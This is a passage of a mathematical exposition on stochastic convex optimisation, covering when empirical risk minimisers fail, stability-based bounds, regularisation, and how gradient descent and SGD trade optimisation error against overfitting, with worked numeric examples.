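With d = 600 and n = 100, there are 2^100 vectors, and each is missing from all 100 subsets with probability 2^(-100). On average, one vector is missing from all of them, and the probability that at least one is missing is about 63%. With n = 200, that probability is practically zero.

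For a smaller target excess risk ε, Feldman includes each vector in V with probability 2ε instead of 1/2. Missing a vector then gives an excess risk of only ε, but it takes about 1/ε times as many samples to see that vector. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, his theorem gives a bad empirical minimiser for any sample of up to 3,125 points.

The original example, with probability 1/2, also shows why uniform convergence takes more data than this. As with the coin-flipping spam filters, there are so many vectors that the luckiest one belongs to noticeably fewer than half of the sampled subsets, and its empirical risk comes within ε of its true risk only when n is of order d/ε². But a vector that belongs to 45% of the subsets has an empirical risk of 0.725, far above the 0.5 of the origin, so the learner would never choose it and the error in its empirical risk does no harm.

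The problem persists when the loss is smooth. Feldman rounded off the corners of the loss and still found an empirical minimiser with an excess risk of 1/128 for n up to d/6. It also persists when the losses are easy to compute. Using an error-correcting code (a set of bit strings, any two of which differ in many places), he built a version with only d/2 different losses, each computable in time proportional to d.

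The Lipschitz constant of the loss matters as well. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 but may be arbitrarily steep, empirical minimisation can fail at every sample size even with only two parameters. In an example with sample size n, 2^n points are spaced evenly around the unit circle, and each has a narrow spike of height 1 that is present in the loss with probability 1/2. With probability 63%, at least one spike appears in none of the sampled losses, and the point beneath it has an excess risk of 1/2. So fixing the number of parameters does not guarantee a rate that holds for all distributions. The slope of the spikes is around 500 billion at n = 20 and quadruples with each further sample.

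### Why d/ε is enough

Feldman left open whether empirical minimisers might need even more than d/ε + 1/ε² samples. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that they do not, apart from a logarithm. If the losses also lie between −1 and 1 and

n ≥ 3d ln(40/ε)/ε + 40/ε²

then with probability at least 3/4 every model whose empirical risk is within ε of that of w* has an excess risk of at most 40ε. The constants are large. Guaranteeing an excess risk of 0.01 with 1,000 parameters would take nearly 800 million samples by this formula, so the table above is a guide to how the requirements scale, and not to how much data to collect.

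The proof uses the fact that some coins are easier to tell apart than others. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that does so 49% of the time takes on the order of 10,000 flips. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes only hundreds, because a rare event has a small variance. In general, distinguishing probabilities of 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε takes about 1/ε² flips, while distinguishing ε from 2ε takes about 1/ε.

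In a convex problem with smooth losses and w* inside the ball, the excess risk behaves like the bias of a coin that rarely lands heads. Let D_Z(w) be the height of loss(·, Z) at w above its tangent at w*. Convexity makes D_Z(w) at least 0, and the Lipschitz condition makes it at most 4. The slopes of the tangents average to zero over D because w* minimises R, so the expected value of D_Z(w) is the excess risk of w. If the excess risk is at least 2ε, the average of D_Z(w) over n samples falls below ε with probability at most exp(−c × εn), for some constant c. A covering of the ball needs about (1/ε)^d centres, and a union bound over them gives a sample size of order d × ln(1/ε)/ε.

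The tangents also contribute a term, because their slopes do not average exactly to zero on the sample. The average slope is a mean of n independent vectors of length at most 1, so its expected squared length is at most 1/n. The term is therefore 1/sqrt(n), which does not depend on d.

Both parts of the argument depend on convexity. For 1-Lipschitz losses that may be non-convex, Cheng and colleagues proved that uniform convergence, empirical minimisation and the best possible method all require d/ε² samples.

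### Problems whose only minimiser is bad

In Feldman's example the origin is also an empirical minimiser, and it minimises the true risk too. The learner therefore fails only if it breaks the tie in favour of a bad minimiser. Strict convexity rules out ties, so it might seem to prevent this failure.

The strictly convex problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed in 2009, with its single bad empirical minimiser, had already disappointed that hope. A data point switches each of the d coordinates on with probability 1/2, and the first part of the loss is the length of w, counting only the coordinates that are on. The second part is a very weak pull of every coordinate towards 1:

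0.01 × [ (w_1 − 1)²/2 + (w_2 − 1)²/4 + (w_3 − 1)²/8 + ... ]

The pull makes the loss strictly convex. The risk of the origin is below 0.01.

Suppose that coordinate j is off in every sample. If w-hat had length below 1, raising w_j slightly would lower the second part of the empirical risk without changing the first, so w-hat must have length 1. The part of w-hat that is on then has length at most 1, so its length is at least its squared length, which is 1/2 on average. The statistical risk of w-hat is therefore at least 1/2.

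A missing coordinate is likely only if d is about 2^n or larger, which means about a thousand parameters for ten samples and a billion for thirty. The failure is also fragile. If the missing coordinate is the 500th, the empirical risk of the origin is only 0.01 × 2^(-500) above the minimum, which ordinary computer arithmetic would lose in rounding.

Feldman asked whether the unique minimiser can also fail when d is only proportional to n. Burla and Livni showed that it can in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026). For every n, there is a convex 1-Lipschitz problem with d = 6n parameters in which, with probability at least 1/2, the unique empirical minimiser has an excess risk above a constant independent of n. The same holds for every model whose empirical risk is within order n^(-3/2) of the lowest. The losses are strongly convex, but their strong convexity constant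 is only n^(-3/2).

Their simplified version, which has 6n² parameters, shows the mechanism. Each data point is a whole number drawn at random between 1 and 2n², so a sample probably contains no repeats and misses nearly all the numbers. The parameters fall into two groups, the "message" and the "code". An error-correcting code assigns every possible sample a codeword, which is a direction in the code group. Moving the code parameters along a sample's codeword leaves the loss unchanged on the numbers in that sample but raises it on all the others. As in Feldman's example, the expected loss can therefore rise without any change in the loss on the sample. The construction must still make the empirical minimiser move in this direction.

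A linear term lowers the loss as the message coordinate for the observed number grows, so minimising the average loss records the sample in the message, with 1/(2 sqrt(n)) in each observed position and 0 elsewhere. A further convex term links the message to the code parameters. It is the maximum, over all possible samples, of the difference between how well the message matches the sample and a small multiple of the inner product between the code parameters and the sample's codeword. The actual sample attains the maximum because the message matches it best. Moving the code parameters towards that sample's codeword lowers the term, and they end up halfway along it. If any two codewords differ in at least a share ρ of their entries, the minimiser incurs an extra loss of ρ/4 on each number outside the sample.

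Random linear terms drawn from a fixed distribution could not by themselves point towards the right codeword for every sample, because linear losses converge uniformly over the ball at rate 1/sqrt(n). The link term works because it can map the record of any sample to the codeword for that sample.

Strong convexity extends the failure to near-minimisers. A model whose empirical risk is within e of the minimum is at most sqrt(2e/λ) away from w-hat. If e is a small enough fraction of λ = n^(-3/2), a Lipschitz loss cannot improve much over this distance. For n = 10,000, an algorithm that gets within about a millionth of the lowest empirical risk may therefore overfit, as gradient descent can if it runs for long enough.

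The constant in the theorem is small. For near-minimisers, the proof's lower bound on the excess risk is below 0.0001, which would exceed 1/sqrt(n) only once n reaches the hundreds of millions. The theorem shows that the excess risk need not go to zero when n and d grow together, even if the empirical minimiser is unique.

### How far one sample can move the minimiser

If λ is not that small, strong convexity guarantees that the empirical minimiser does well, regardless of the number of parameters. The proof uses stability rather than uniform convergence. Stability means that the learner's output hardly changes when one data point changes.

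Let each loss be convex and Lipschitz with constant L over a convex class, and let the empirical risk be strongly convex with constant λ. Take a sample and swap one of its points, Z_i, for another point Z'. Write R-hat and R-hat' for the two empirical risks, and w-hat and w' for their minimisers. Strong convexity gives one inequality for each minimiser:

R-hat(w') − R-hat(w-hat) ≥ (λ/2) ||w' − w-hat||²

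R-hat'(w-hat) − R-hat'(w') ≥ (λ/2) ||w' − w-hat||²

Add them. On the left, the n − 1 points that the two samples share cancel, and only the swapped points remain:

(1/n) × [loss(w', Z_i) − loss(w-hat, Z_i) + loss(w-hat, Z') − loss(w', Z')] ≥ λ ||w' − w-hat||²

By the Lipschitz condition, each of the two differences in the bracket is at most L ||w' − w-hat||. Dividing by the distance leaves

||w' − w-hat|| ≤ 2L/(λn)

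So one of the n samples moves the minimiser by at most a constant times 1/n, whatever the number of dimensions, and changes the loss at any data point by at most 2L²/(λn).

To get from stability to risk, let Z' be a fresh draw from D. Then w' is a model trained without Z_i, so the expected value of loss(w', Z_i) is the expected statistical risk of the learner. The expected value of loss(w-hat, Z_i), averaged over i, is its expected training risk. The two losses differ by at most 2L²/(λn). Training risk is therefore optimistic by at most that much on average:

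E[R(w-hat)] − E[R-hat(w-hat)] ≤ 2L²/(λn)

Finally, R-hat(w-hat) is at most R-hat(w*), whose expected value is R(w*), because w* does not depend on the sample. Hence

E[R(w-hat)] − R(w*) ≤ 2L²/(λn)

With L = λ = 1 and 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.0002, whether the model has ten parameters or ten billion. With the curvature in Burla and Livni's problem, λ = n^(-3/2), the bound is 2 × sqrt(n), which is necessarily too large to be useful.

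The upper bound becomes useless once λ falls to about 1/n, but it isn't known whether the learner does that badly there. For λ between n^(-3/2) and n^(-1/2), Burla and Livni constructed problems in which the excess risk is at least of order 1/(λ n^(3/2)), a factor of sqrt(n) below the upper bound. At n = 10,000 and λ = 0.0001, the lower bound is of order 0.01 and the upper bound is 2.

### Adding the curvature

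If the losses are convex but have no curvature of their own, the learner can add some. Regularised empirical minimisation minimises

R-hat(w) + (λ/2) ||w||²

Let w_λ be its minimiser. The penalty is the same for every sample, so it cancels in the swap along with the losses on the shared points, and the stability proof still holds with L as the Lipschitz constant of the original loss. The training risk of w_λ is again below its true risk by at most 2L²/(λn) on average.

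Because w_λ minimises the penalised objective, its value there is no higher than that of w*. If the class is a ball of radius B around the origin, the penalty at w* is at most λB²/2. Combining the two gives

E[R(w_λ)] − R(w*) ≤ λB²/2 + 2L²/(λn)

The first term is the price of the penalty, which pulls the solution away from w*, and the second is the price of an unstable solution. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

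λ = 2L/(B sqrt(n))

and the bound is then 2LB/sqrt(n). With L = B = 1, an excess risk of 0.01 takes 40,000 samples. Since 1/sqrt(n) is also the best possible worst-case rate, only the constant is left to improve.

The next table gives the bound for L = B = 1 and three values of λ.

| λ | Penalty term | Stability term, n = 10,000 | Total, n = 10,000 | Total, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.002 |
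| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0101 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.1 |

The right λ falls from 0.02 to 0.002 as the sample grows a hundredfold. A learner who keeps it at 0.2 gains almost nothing from the extra data, because the penalty term does not depend on n. The same bias kept the penalised bus learner at 4.76.

The penalty works in the bad examples. In Feldman's problem, it breaks the tie in favour of the origin. In Burla and Livni's problem, the push towards the codeword is of order n^(-3/2), so a penalty with λ of order n^(-1/2) keeps the code parameters within about 1/n of zero. The regularised solution is only an approximate empirical minimiser, because its training risk is higher than that of w-hat by up to LB/sqrt(n). Every convex Lipschitz problem thus has a good solution within order n^(-1/2) of the lowest empirical risk, but in some problems all solutions within order n^(-3/2)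 of it are bad. Burla and Livni leave open what happens between these two orders.

The penalty has to be curved. Feldman showed that the lasso penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, does not help in the worst case. This penalty is linear where all parameters are positive, so he could shift his example to that region and subtract the penalty from the loss in advance, which cancels it.

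The bound 2LB/sqrt(n) does not contain d, so adding parameters does not loosen it if L and B, the limit on the length of the parameter vector, stay fixed. But B can grow with d. Suppose that each parameter may be anywhere between −1 and 1. The corners of this box are at a distance sqrt(d) from the origin, so B = sqrt(d), and with L = 1 the bound is 2 × sqrt(d/n). For some problems on the box, no method can improve on this order. Cheng and colleagues gave an example with linear losses in which each coordinate has an unknown sign and each sample is one flip of a slightly biased coin for one random coordinate. Any method needs on the order of d/ε² samples to find most of the signs.

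### Guarantees with high probability

The stability bound holds on average over samples, so by Markov's inequality the excess risk is at most 2L²/(δλn) with probability 1 − δ. This matches the 2009 bound up to a factor of two. Whether log(1/δ) could replace the factor 1/δ remained open.

We cannot answer this using uniform convergence, because with many parameters it can fail for these losses even among models close to w*. Using stability alone is also difficult, because the standard high-probability bounds compare the training risk of w-hat with its statistical risk, and that difference is of order 1/sqrt(n) even for a learner that always returns the same model.

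Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, got around this by combining stability with the Bernstein condition, under which the sampling error shrinks along with the excess risk. Strongly convex Lipschitz losses satisfy the condition with c = 2L²/λ, and the result, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

R(w-hat) − R(w*) ≤ constant × L² log(n) log(1/δ) / (λn)

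In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed the factor log(n). The quantity to control is a sum of n terms, each of which depends slightly on the whole sample. Earlier proofs had grouped the samples into blocks of doubling size and paid for each of the roughly log(n) levels. The new proof handles all pairs of samples together. It gives

R(w-hat) − R(w*) ≤ 1310 × L² log(e²/δ) / (λn)

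where e is 2.718. The bound needs neither smooth losses nor a limit on d. It also covers problems with several empirical minimisers, as long as the empirical risk grows quadratically with the distance from the set of minimisers.

With its explicit constant, the new bound is smaller than Markov's only when δ is below about 1 in 7,000. For L = λ = 1 and ten million samples, Markov's inequality gives 0.000004 at δ = 0.05, and the new bound gives 0.00065. At δ = one in a million, Markov's gives 0.2 and the new bound gives 0.002. For regularised minimisation with λ = 2L/(B sqrt(n)), the new bound implies an excess risk of order LB log(1/δ)/sqrt(n) with high probability, which again does not depend on d.

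### How typical the bad problems are

Burla and Livni themselves raise the objection that these examples were designed to fail. Their theorem covers all the minimisers of one worst-case problem and does not address typical problems. A thought experiment by Chiang and colleagues about models with more parameters than data motivated their work. In it, one picks a random solution that fits the data and tests it on new data. If such solutions usually do well, the shape of the empirical risk explains why these models work, and the choice of algorithm hardly matters.

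Burla and Livni reply that stochastic gradient descent and regularised minimisation reach a rate of 1/sqrt(n) on every convex Lipschitz problem, including those designed to make empirical minimisation fail. An explanation of these algorithms' success must therefore hold on every such problem too, and the claim that most empirical minimisers are good does not.

For many common models, the empirical minimiser has a dimension-free guarantee even without a penalty. If the loss is linear in w, the gap between R-hat(w) and R(w) is the inner product of w with the error of a sample mean. For data vectors of length at most 1, this error has a typical length of at most 1/sqrt(n), so uniform convergence holds at that rate on the unit ball for any d. A standard extension covers Lipschitz losses that depend on w only through its inner product with the input, as in logistic regression. A spam filter with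 a million word weights can therefore have such a guarantee if its inputs and weight vector have bounded length.

The losses in the bad examples depend on w in many directions at once, through a maximum over exponentially many codewords or through the length of w restricted to a random half of its coordinates. Burla and Livni's lower bounds also don't yet apply to smooth losses. For smooth losses with d proportional to n, Feldman's example shows that some empirical minimisers can be bad, but the same example also has a good one that the learner could choose.

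## Algorithmic convergence and statistical convergence

The theorems so far concern w-hat, or models whose empirical risk is close enough to the minimum. Unless there is a formula for w-hat, a computer can only approach it step by step, and it returns w_t, the model after t steps.

Take what Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, call the centralised setting, in which all the data sit at a single location. Two separate limits then determine how good w_t is. If the sample stays fixed and the number of steps grows, w_t approaches w-hat. If the sample grows, w-hat approaches w*. Fang and colleagues call the speed in t the algorithmic convergence rate and the speed in n the statistical learning rate. The triangle inequality joins the two:

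||w_t − w*|| ≤ ||w_t − w-hat|| + ||w-hat − w*||

The bus learner can illustrate this with gradient descent, which moves the model against the slope of the empirical risk, by an amount proportional to a step size η:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η × (gradient of R-hat at w_t)

In the bus problem the gradient is 2(w − m), so with η = 0.25 each step halves the distance to the sample mean m. Suppose 100 arrivals average 5.1 minutes and the learner starts from 0. The model is within 0.005 of 5.1 after ten steps and within 0.000005 after twenty, but it is still about 0.1 from the true mean of 5, and more steps will not bring it closer. A learner who always stops after three steps returns seven eighths of the sample mean, so with unlimited data the model converges to 4.375 instead of 5.

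The inequality gives an upper bound, so w_t can be close to w* without being close to w-hat. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) constructs two convex problems, each with a number of parameters of order n², in which an algorithm reaches one goal but not the other. In the first, gradient descent takes n steps with a step size of order 1/sqrt(n) and brings the empirical risk to within order 1/sqrt(n) of its minimum, but with probability at least 1/6 the excess risk is above a constant that doesn't depend on n. In the second, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes a single pass over the data and reaches an excess risk of order 1/sqrt(n), the best possible rate, but with probability at least 1/2 its empirical risk stays a constant above the minimum.

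### How many steps gradient descent takes

Suppose that the curvature of the empirical risk lies between λ and β in every direction. The ratio κ = β/λ is the condition number. A step size much above 1/β would overshoot in the steepest direction, so take η = 1/β. In the flattest direction, each step then removes only a share λ/β = 1/κ of the remaining distance. This direction sets the pace, and the standard guarantee is

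R-hat(w_t) − R-hat(w-hat) ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × (starting gap)

The right side is at most exp(−t/κ) times the starting gap. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) notes that machine learning researchers call this geometric convergence and optimisation researchers call it linear convergence, although the error falls exponentially.

Without a lower limit λ on the curvature, convergence is slower. If the empirical risk is convex and its curvature is at most β, gradient descent from the origin with η ≤ 1/β satisfies, for any model u,

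R-hat(w_t) ≤ R-hat(u) + ||u||² / (2ηt)

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove a slightly stronger version in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Setting u = w-hat gives a rate of 1/t. If the losses are Lipschitz but may have corners, the average of the iterates after T steps has a gap of order η + 1/(ηT), which is of order 1/sqrt(T) for the best step size η.

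The table compares the three guarantees, with a condition number of 100 in the strongly convex case and all other constants, including the starting gap, set to 1.

| Empirical risk | Guaranteed gap | Steps to 0.001 | Steps to 10^(-12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex and smooth | exp(−t/100) | 690 | 2,760 |
| Convex and smooth | 1/(2t) | 500 | 500 billion |
| Convex and Lipschitz | 1/sqrt(t) | 1 million | 10^24 |

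If the statistical error, R(w-hat) − R(w*), is 0.001 and any remaining gap in empirical risk adds to it one for one, the total error in the strongly convex case is about 0.011 after 460 steps, 0.002 after 690, 0.0011 after 920 and 0.001 after 2,760. The last 1,840 steps, two thirds of the computation, reduce the risk on new data by at most 0.0001. Halving the statistical error would take more data.

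Adding the optimisation and statistical errors one for one is a simplification, because gradient descent lowers R-hat, while the goal is a low R. For linear models whose statistical risk is strongly convex, Avetisyan and colleagues show that a gap of e in empirical risk adds at most 2e to the risk on new data, on top of the statistical error. For general strongly convex losses, the increase can be as large as L × sqrt(2e/λ). With L = λ = 1, limiting it to at most 0.001 requires e to be at most 0.0000005. At a condition number of 100, this takes about 1,450 steps, instead of the 690 needed if the errors added one for one.

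Excess statistical risk can grow as the square root of excess empirical risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which the loss is the length of w over a random half of the coordinates, as in their strictly convex problem, but with ||w||²/2 added in place of the weak pull towards 1. If some coordinate is off in every sample point, moving 0.014 along it from the minimiser w = 0 raises the empirical risk by only 0.0001. The same move raises the statistical risk by 0.0072, because half of all new data points have that coordinate on.

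### Learning under a time budget

When computing time is plentiful, taking 2,760 steps in the bus problem does the learner no harm. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) considers what changes when computing time is limited. The learner chooses the model class, the number of samples to use and the accuracy ρ of the optimisation to minimise the sum of approximation, estimation and optimisation error, subject to limits on the available samples and the computing time. A problem is small-scale if the samples run out first. The learner can then optimise until the optimisation error is negligible, and the classical theory applies. In a large-scale problem the time runs out first, so optimising more accurately leaves less time for processing data.

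Gradient descent shows the conflict because every step reads the whole sample. With n samples and d parameters, each step takes about n × d operations. Suppose that d = 10, κ = 100, the target excess risk is 0.001, and the estimation error falls as 1/n up to logarithms. By Bottou and Bousquet's formulas, with constants dropped, reaching the target takes 69,000 samples and 690 steps, or about 480 million operations. If the learner has ten times as many samples but can do only the same number of operations, it can take only 69 steps on the full sample, which leaves the optimisation error at half its starting value. It does better to discard nine tenths of the data and take all 690 steps.

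SGD avoids this because each step takes d operations regardless of n. But one random data point gives only a noisy estimate of the slope, so the number of steps to reach accuracy ρ grows as 1/ρ instead of log(1/ρ). Reaching 10^(-12) takes gradient descent four times as many steps as reaching 0.001, and takes SGD a billion times as many. Bottou and Bousquet bound the number of SGD steps by νκ²/ρ, where ν is an upper limit on the effective dimension, here set to 10. They also considered versions of both algorithms that know the Hessian at the minimum in advance and use it to rescale every step. The next table gives the operations needed for an excess risk of 0.001 by their formulas, again without constants.

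| Algorithm | Estimation error falls as 1/n | Estimation error falls as 1/sqrt(n) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 480 million | 480 billion |
| Gradient descent, known Hessian | 1.3 million | 1.3 billion |
| SGD | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| SGD, known Hessian | 1 million | 1 million |

SGD's entries are the same in both columns because its number of steps does not depend on n. According to Bottou and Bousquet, the SGD bound is already a kind of guarantee for new data, and its fast rate overrides the slower rate assumed in the right-hand column. They concluded that stochastic algorithms generalise best "despite being the worst optimization algorithms". Their conclusion concerns the limit of small errors. With the 1/n rate and a condition number of 100, plain SGD overtakes plain gradient descent only for error targets below about 0.00005. In this example, knowing the Hessian matters more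 than the choice between stochastic and full gradients, though a learner must do extra work to obtain it.

SGD also has a practical advantage at the start of training. If the bus learner's guess is 0 minutes, nearly every arrival pulls it upwards, so reading a hundred before updating the guess is wasteful. Near 5 minutes, half the arrivals pull it up and half pull it down, so SGD makes little progress. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* shows the same pattern with logistic loss on RCV1, a collection of news stories. SGD cut the empirical risk steeply, then slowed sharply after one or two passes over the data. Over ten passes it stayed well ahead of L-BFGS, a refined full-gradient method, which would have overtaken it in a longer run. The comparison somewhat favours SGD, since the experimenters ran it repeatedly with different step sizes to find a good one.

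### One pass over the data

SGD can work without the empirical risk. Let w_k be the model just before data point Z_k arrives. Since w_k depends only on earlier points, Z_k is a draw from D independent of w_k, and the expected gradient of loss(w_k, Z_k) is the gradient of the statistical risk R at w_k. A single pass is therefore noisy gradient descent on R. Statisticians call this stochastic approximation, and it goes back to a 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro. They call minimising R-hat on a stored sample sample average approximation.

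In the bus problem the two approaches give the same answer. Avetisyan and colleagues take a step size of 1/(2k) at the k-th arrival, which turns the update into

w_{k+1} = (1 − 1/k) × w_k + (1/k) × Z_k

The first arrival replaces the starting guess, the second makes the model the average of the first two, and after 100 arrivals the model is exactly their mean, w-hat. The learner computes this without storing the individual arrivals.

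For general convex losses the model after one pass differs from w-hat, but it has its own guarantee. Let L be the Lipschitz constant and let the starting point be within B of w*. Squaring the distance to w* after a step with gradient g_k gives

||w_{k+1} − w*||² ≤ ||w_k − w*||² − 2η × g_k · (w_k − w*) + η²L²

Convexity makes g_k · (w_k − w*) at least as large as loss(w_k, Z_k) − loss(w*, Z_k). Now add up the inequalities for all n data points. Neighbouring distances cancel, and dividing by 2ηn leaves

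average of [loss(w_k, Z_k) − loss(w*, Z_k)] ≤ B²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2

Because w_k does not depend on Z_k, the expected value of the left side is the average excess risk of the models w_1 to w_n. By convexity, the excess risk of the averaged model is no higher than this average. With η = B/(L sqrt(n)), the right side is LB/sqrt(n), regardless of the number of parameters.

If L = B = 1, an excess risk of 0.01 takes 10,000 samples and 10,000 gradients. The corresponding bound for regularised empirical minimisation, 2LB/sqrt(n), requires 40,000 samples and holds for an exact solution. Avetisyan and colleagues show that an approximate solution suffices if its penalised empirical risk is within ε³/(128L²B²) of the minimum, which for ε = 0.01 is about eight billionths. Up to constants and logarithms, the two approaches need the same amount of data but differ in computation.

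When the losses are strongly convex with constant λ, a step size of 1/(λk) gives a bound of order log(n)/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most

L² × [1 + log(n) + 4 log(1/δ)] / (λn)

For L = λ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.0022, about half of the 0.004 that Markov's inequality gave for the exact empirical minimiser.

One pass of SGD can match the precision of w-hat in the limit. The last model usually can't, because it still carries the noise of the most recent steps. In the bus problem, a step size of 0.5 × k^(-3/4) leaves the last model with a typical error of about 0.022 after 10,000 arrivals, compared with 0.01 for the sample mean. Averaging the models of all the steps, which Ruppert proposed in 1988 and Polyak and Juditsky developed in 1992, cancels the noise and reduces the typical error to about 0.01. Avetisyan and colleagues give the classical result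 for a smooth risk with positive curvature at w* and step sizes proportional to k^(-a), with a between 1/2 and 1. The averaged model is then approximately normal around w* with covariance H^(-1) S H^(-1)/n. This is the limit law of w-hat, and the algorithm reaches it without computing or inverting a Hessian.

The proofs assume that w_k is independent of the data point Z_k used to update it, which is true only during the first pass over the data. From the second pass on, w_k depends on Z_k, so the expected gradient is no longer the gradient of R.

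### When finishing the optimisation hurts

In the examples with a condition number of 100, extra steps wasted computation but did no harm. For some problems, they make the model worse. We can again use stability to bound this harm, by asking how far apart two models are after T steps of gradient descent on samples that differ in one data point.

If the losses are convex and smooth, a gradient step on the same loss with η ≤ 2/β never moves two models further apart. Only the swapped point can separate them, by at most 2ηL/n per step. After T steps the models are at most 2LηT/n apart, and the loss at any data point differs by at most 2L²ηT/n. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the same bound for SGD. As with regularised minimisation, this limits how much lower the training risk is than the statistical risk on average. Setting u = w* in the inequality for R-hat(w_t) bounds the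 rest, and together, for η ≤ 1/β and w* within B of the origin,

E[R(w_T)] − R(w*) ≤ B²/(2ηT) + 2L²ηT/n

This is the bound for regularised minimisation from the previous section with λ replaced by 1/(ηT). Stopping early therefore has the same guarantee as adding a penalty, and each further step corresponds to weakening the penalty slightly. For L = B = β = 1 and 10,000 samples, the best choice is λ = 0.02, or 50 steps with η = 1, and either gives a bound of 0.02. After 5,000 steps the bound is 1 and no longer guarantees anything, although the model may still be fine.

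Gradient descent is less stable on losses with corners. Suppose the loss is |w| and two models are at 0.001 and −0.001. A step with η = 0.1 moves them to −0.099 and 0.099, which multiplies the distance between them by 99. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) bounds this growth. For two models w and v with gradients g and h of the same convex loss, (g − h) · (w − v) is never negative, so a step adds at most (2ηL)² to their squared distance. After T steps, the corners have added at most 2ηL × sqrt(T) to the distance. With L = 1, the full bound on the distance is 4 × (η sqrt(T) + ηT/n), and the paper gives examples in which the distance is of this order.

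Adding the optimisation error gives an upper bound on the excess risk of order

1/(ηT) + η sqrt(T) + ηT/n

Livni (2024) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the first two terms are unavoidable if the number of parameters is at least of order n + T^(1/3). With the usual step size of 1/sqrt(T), the second term is 1. Gradient descent then has a worst-case excess risk of order d/n + 1/sqrt(n), no better than that of an arbitrary empirical minimiser.

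The third term grows during very long training, even with tiny steps. Burla and Livni constructed problems with 6n parameters in which the excess risk is at least of order sqrt(ηT/n^1.5), with probability at least 1/2, once ηT exceeds sqrt(n). The following table sets n = 10,000 and ignores constants. An entry of 1 or more means the bound allows complete failure.

| Steps T | Step size η | 1/(ηT) | η sqrt(T) | ηT/n | Lower bound |
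|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 10^(-2) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | – |
| 10^8 | 10^(-6) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| 10^12 | 10^(-8) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10^16 | 10^(-10) | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

The row with 10^8 steps is the safe choice, with T = n², η = n^(-3/2) and all three terms equal to 1/sqrt(n). The two longer runs have much smaller optimisation errors but do worse on Burla and Livni's problems. For 10^12 steps, the true worst case is between 0.1 and 1, since the upper and lower bounds don't yet meet.

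The overfitting develops gradually. In a simplified version of the construction, the first step of gradient descent encodes the training sample, and later steps move slowly towards the bad model. After t steps with step size η, gradient descent has covered roughly a fraction 1 − (1 − 2ηγ)^t of the distance, where γ is a very small number built into the loss. If it stops well before 1/(2ηγ) steps, it has barely moved towards the bad model.

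The safe choice, full-batch gradient descent with n² steps, computes n gradients at each step, or 10^12 in total for a sample of 10,000. One pass of SGD reaches the same order of excess risk with 10,000 gradients. Livni points out that any method using only full gradients needs at least about n² steps for a guarantee that does not depend on the dimension d.

In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) showed that a second pass can make SGD's excess risk worse. With a step size of order 1/sqrt(n), the excess risk is of order 1/sqrt(n) after one pass and can be a constant after two. From the end of the second pass on, the worst-case excess risk is of order 1/(ηT) + η sqrt(T), where η is the step size and T is the total number of steps. For 10,000 samples and two passes, even the best step size gives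 about 0.17, compared with 0.01 for a single pass. Getting back to order 0.01 takes about 10,000 passes with very small steps.

The reason is the same as for gradient descent. During the first pass the parameters can encode only the examples already seen, so gradient steps can't move them towards a model that overfits the whole sample. After one pass they can encode the entire sample. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open how quickly overfitting develops within the second pass. Their examples use non-smooth losses and more than 500 parameters per data point. They also ask whether the effect can occur for linear predictors of bounded norm, where uniform convergence holds. For smooth losses, the stability bound ηT/n grows at the same rate in every pass, so with a suitable step size a second pass does little harm.

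### Early stopping in logistic regression

Long training can cause overfitting even with an ordinary loss such as the logistic loss. In the one-parameter logistic example, a sample of ten points is often separable, and w then grows for as long as the algorithm runs. Gradient descent from 0 with a step size of 1 passes the best value, w* = 2.2, between the ninth and tenth steps. After about 22,000 steps it reaches w = 10, where the statistical risk is three times its value at w*.

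Wu and colleagues studied this effect in a model with many parameters, where the inputs are normally distributed and the labels follow a true logistic model w* with a constant amount of noise. If the inputs have at least as many independent directions as there are data points, the training data are always separable, so the length of w again grows without limit. Its direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, the separating boundary furthest from the nearest training point. Wu and colleagues proved that as this happens, the statistical logistic risk goes to infinity and the predicted probabilities stay a fixed distance from the true ones on average.

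Gradient descent works if it stops at the right time. Their rule stops it at the first step where the training risk is no higher than that of the true model w*. In the ten-point example, w* has a training risk of 0.105, so the rule stops at the tenth step, with w = 2.26. They proved that, with a closely related rule, the excess logistic risk goes to zero as n grows for every problem of this kind, and the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones. If w* has length of order 1 and the d inputs are independent with equal variance, the excess risk is of order d/n up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation with 2,000 parameters and 1,000 samples, both the excess logistic risk and the excess error rate were small at a suitable stopping time and rose as gradient descent went on to fit the training data perfectly.

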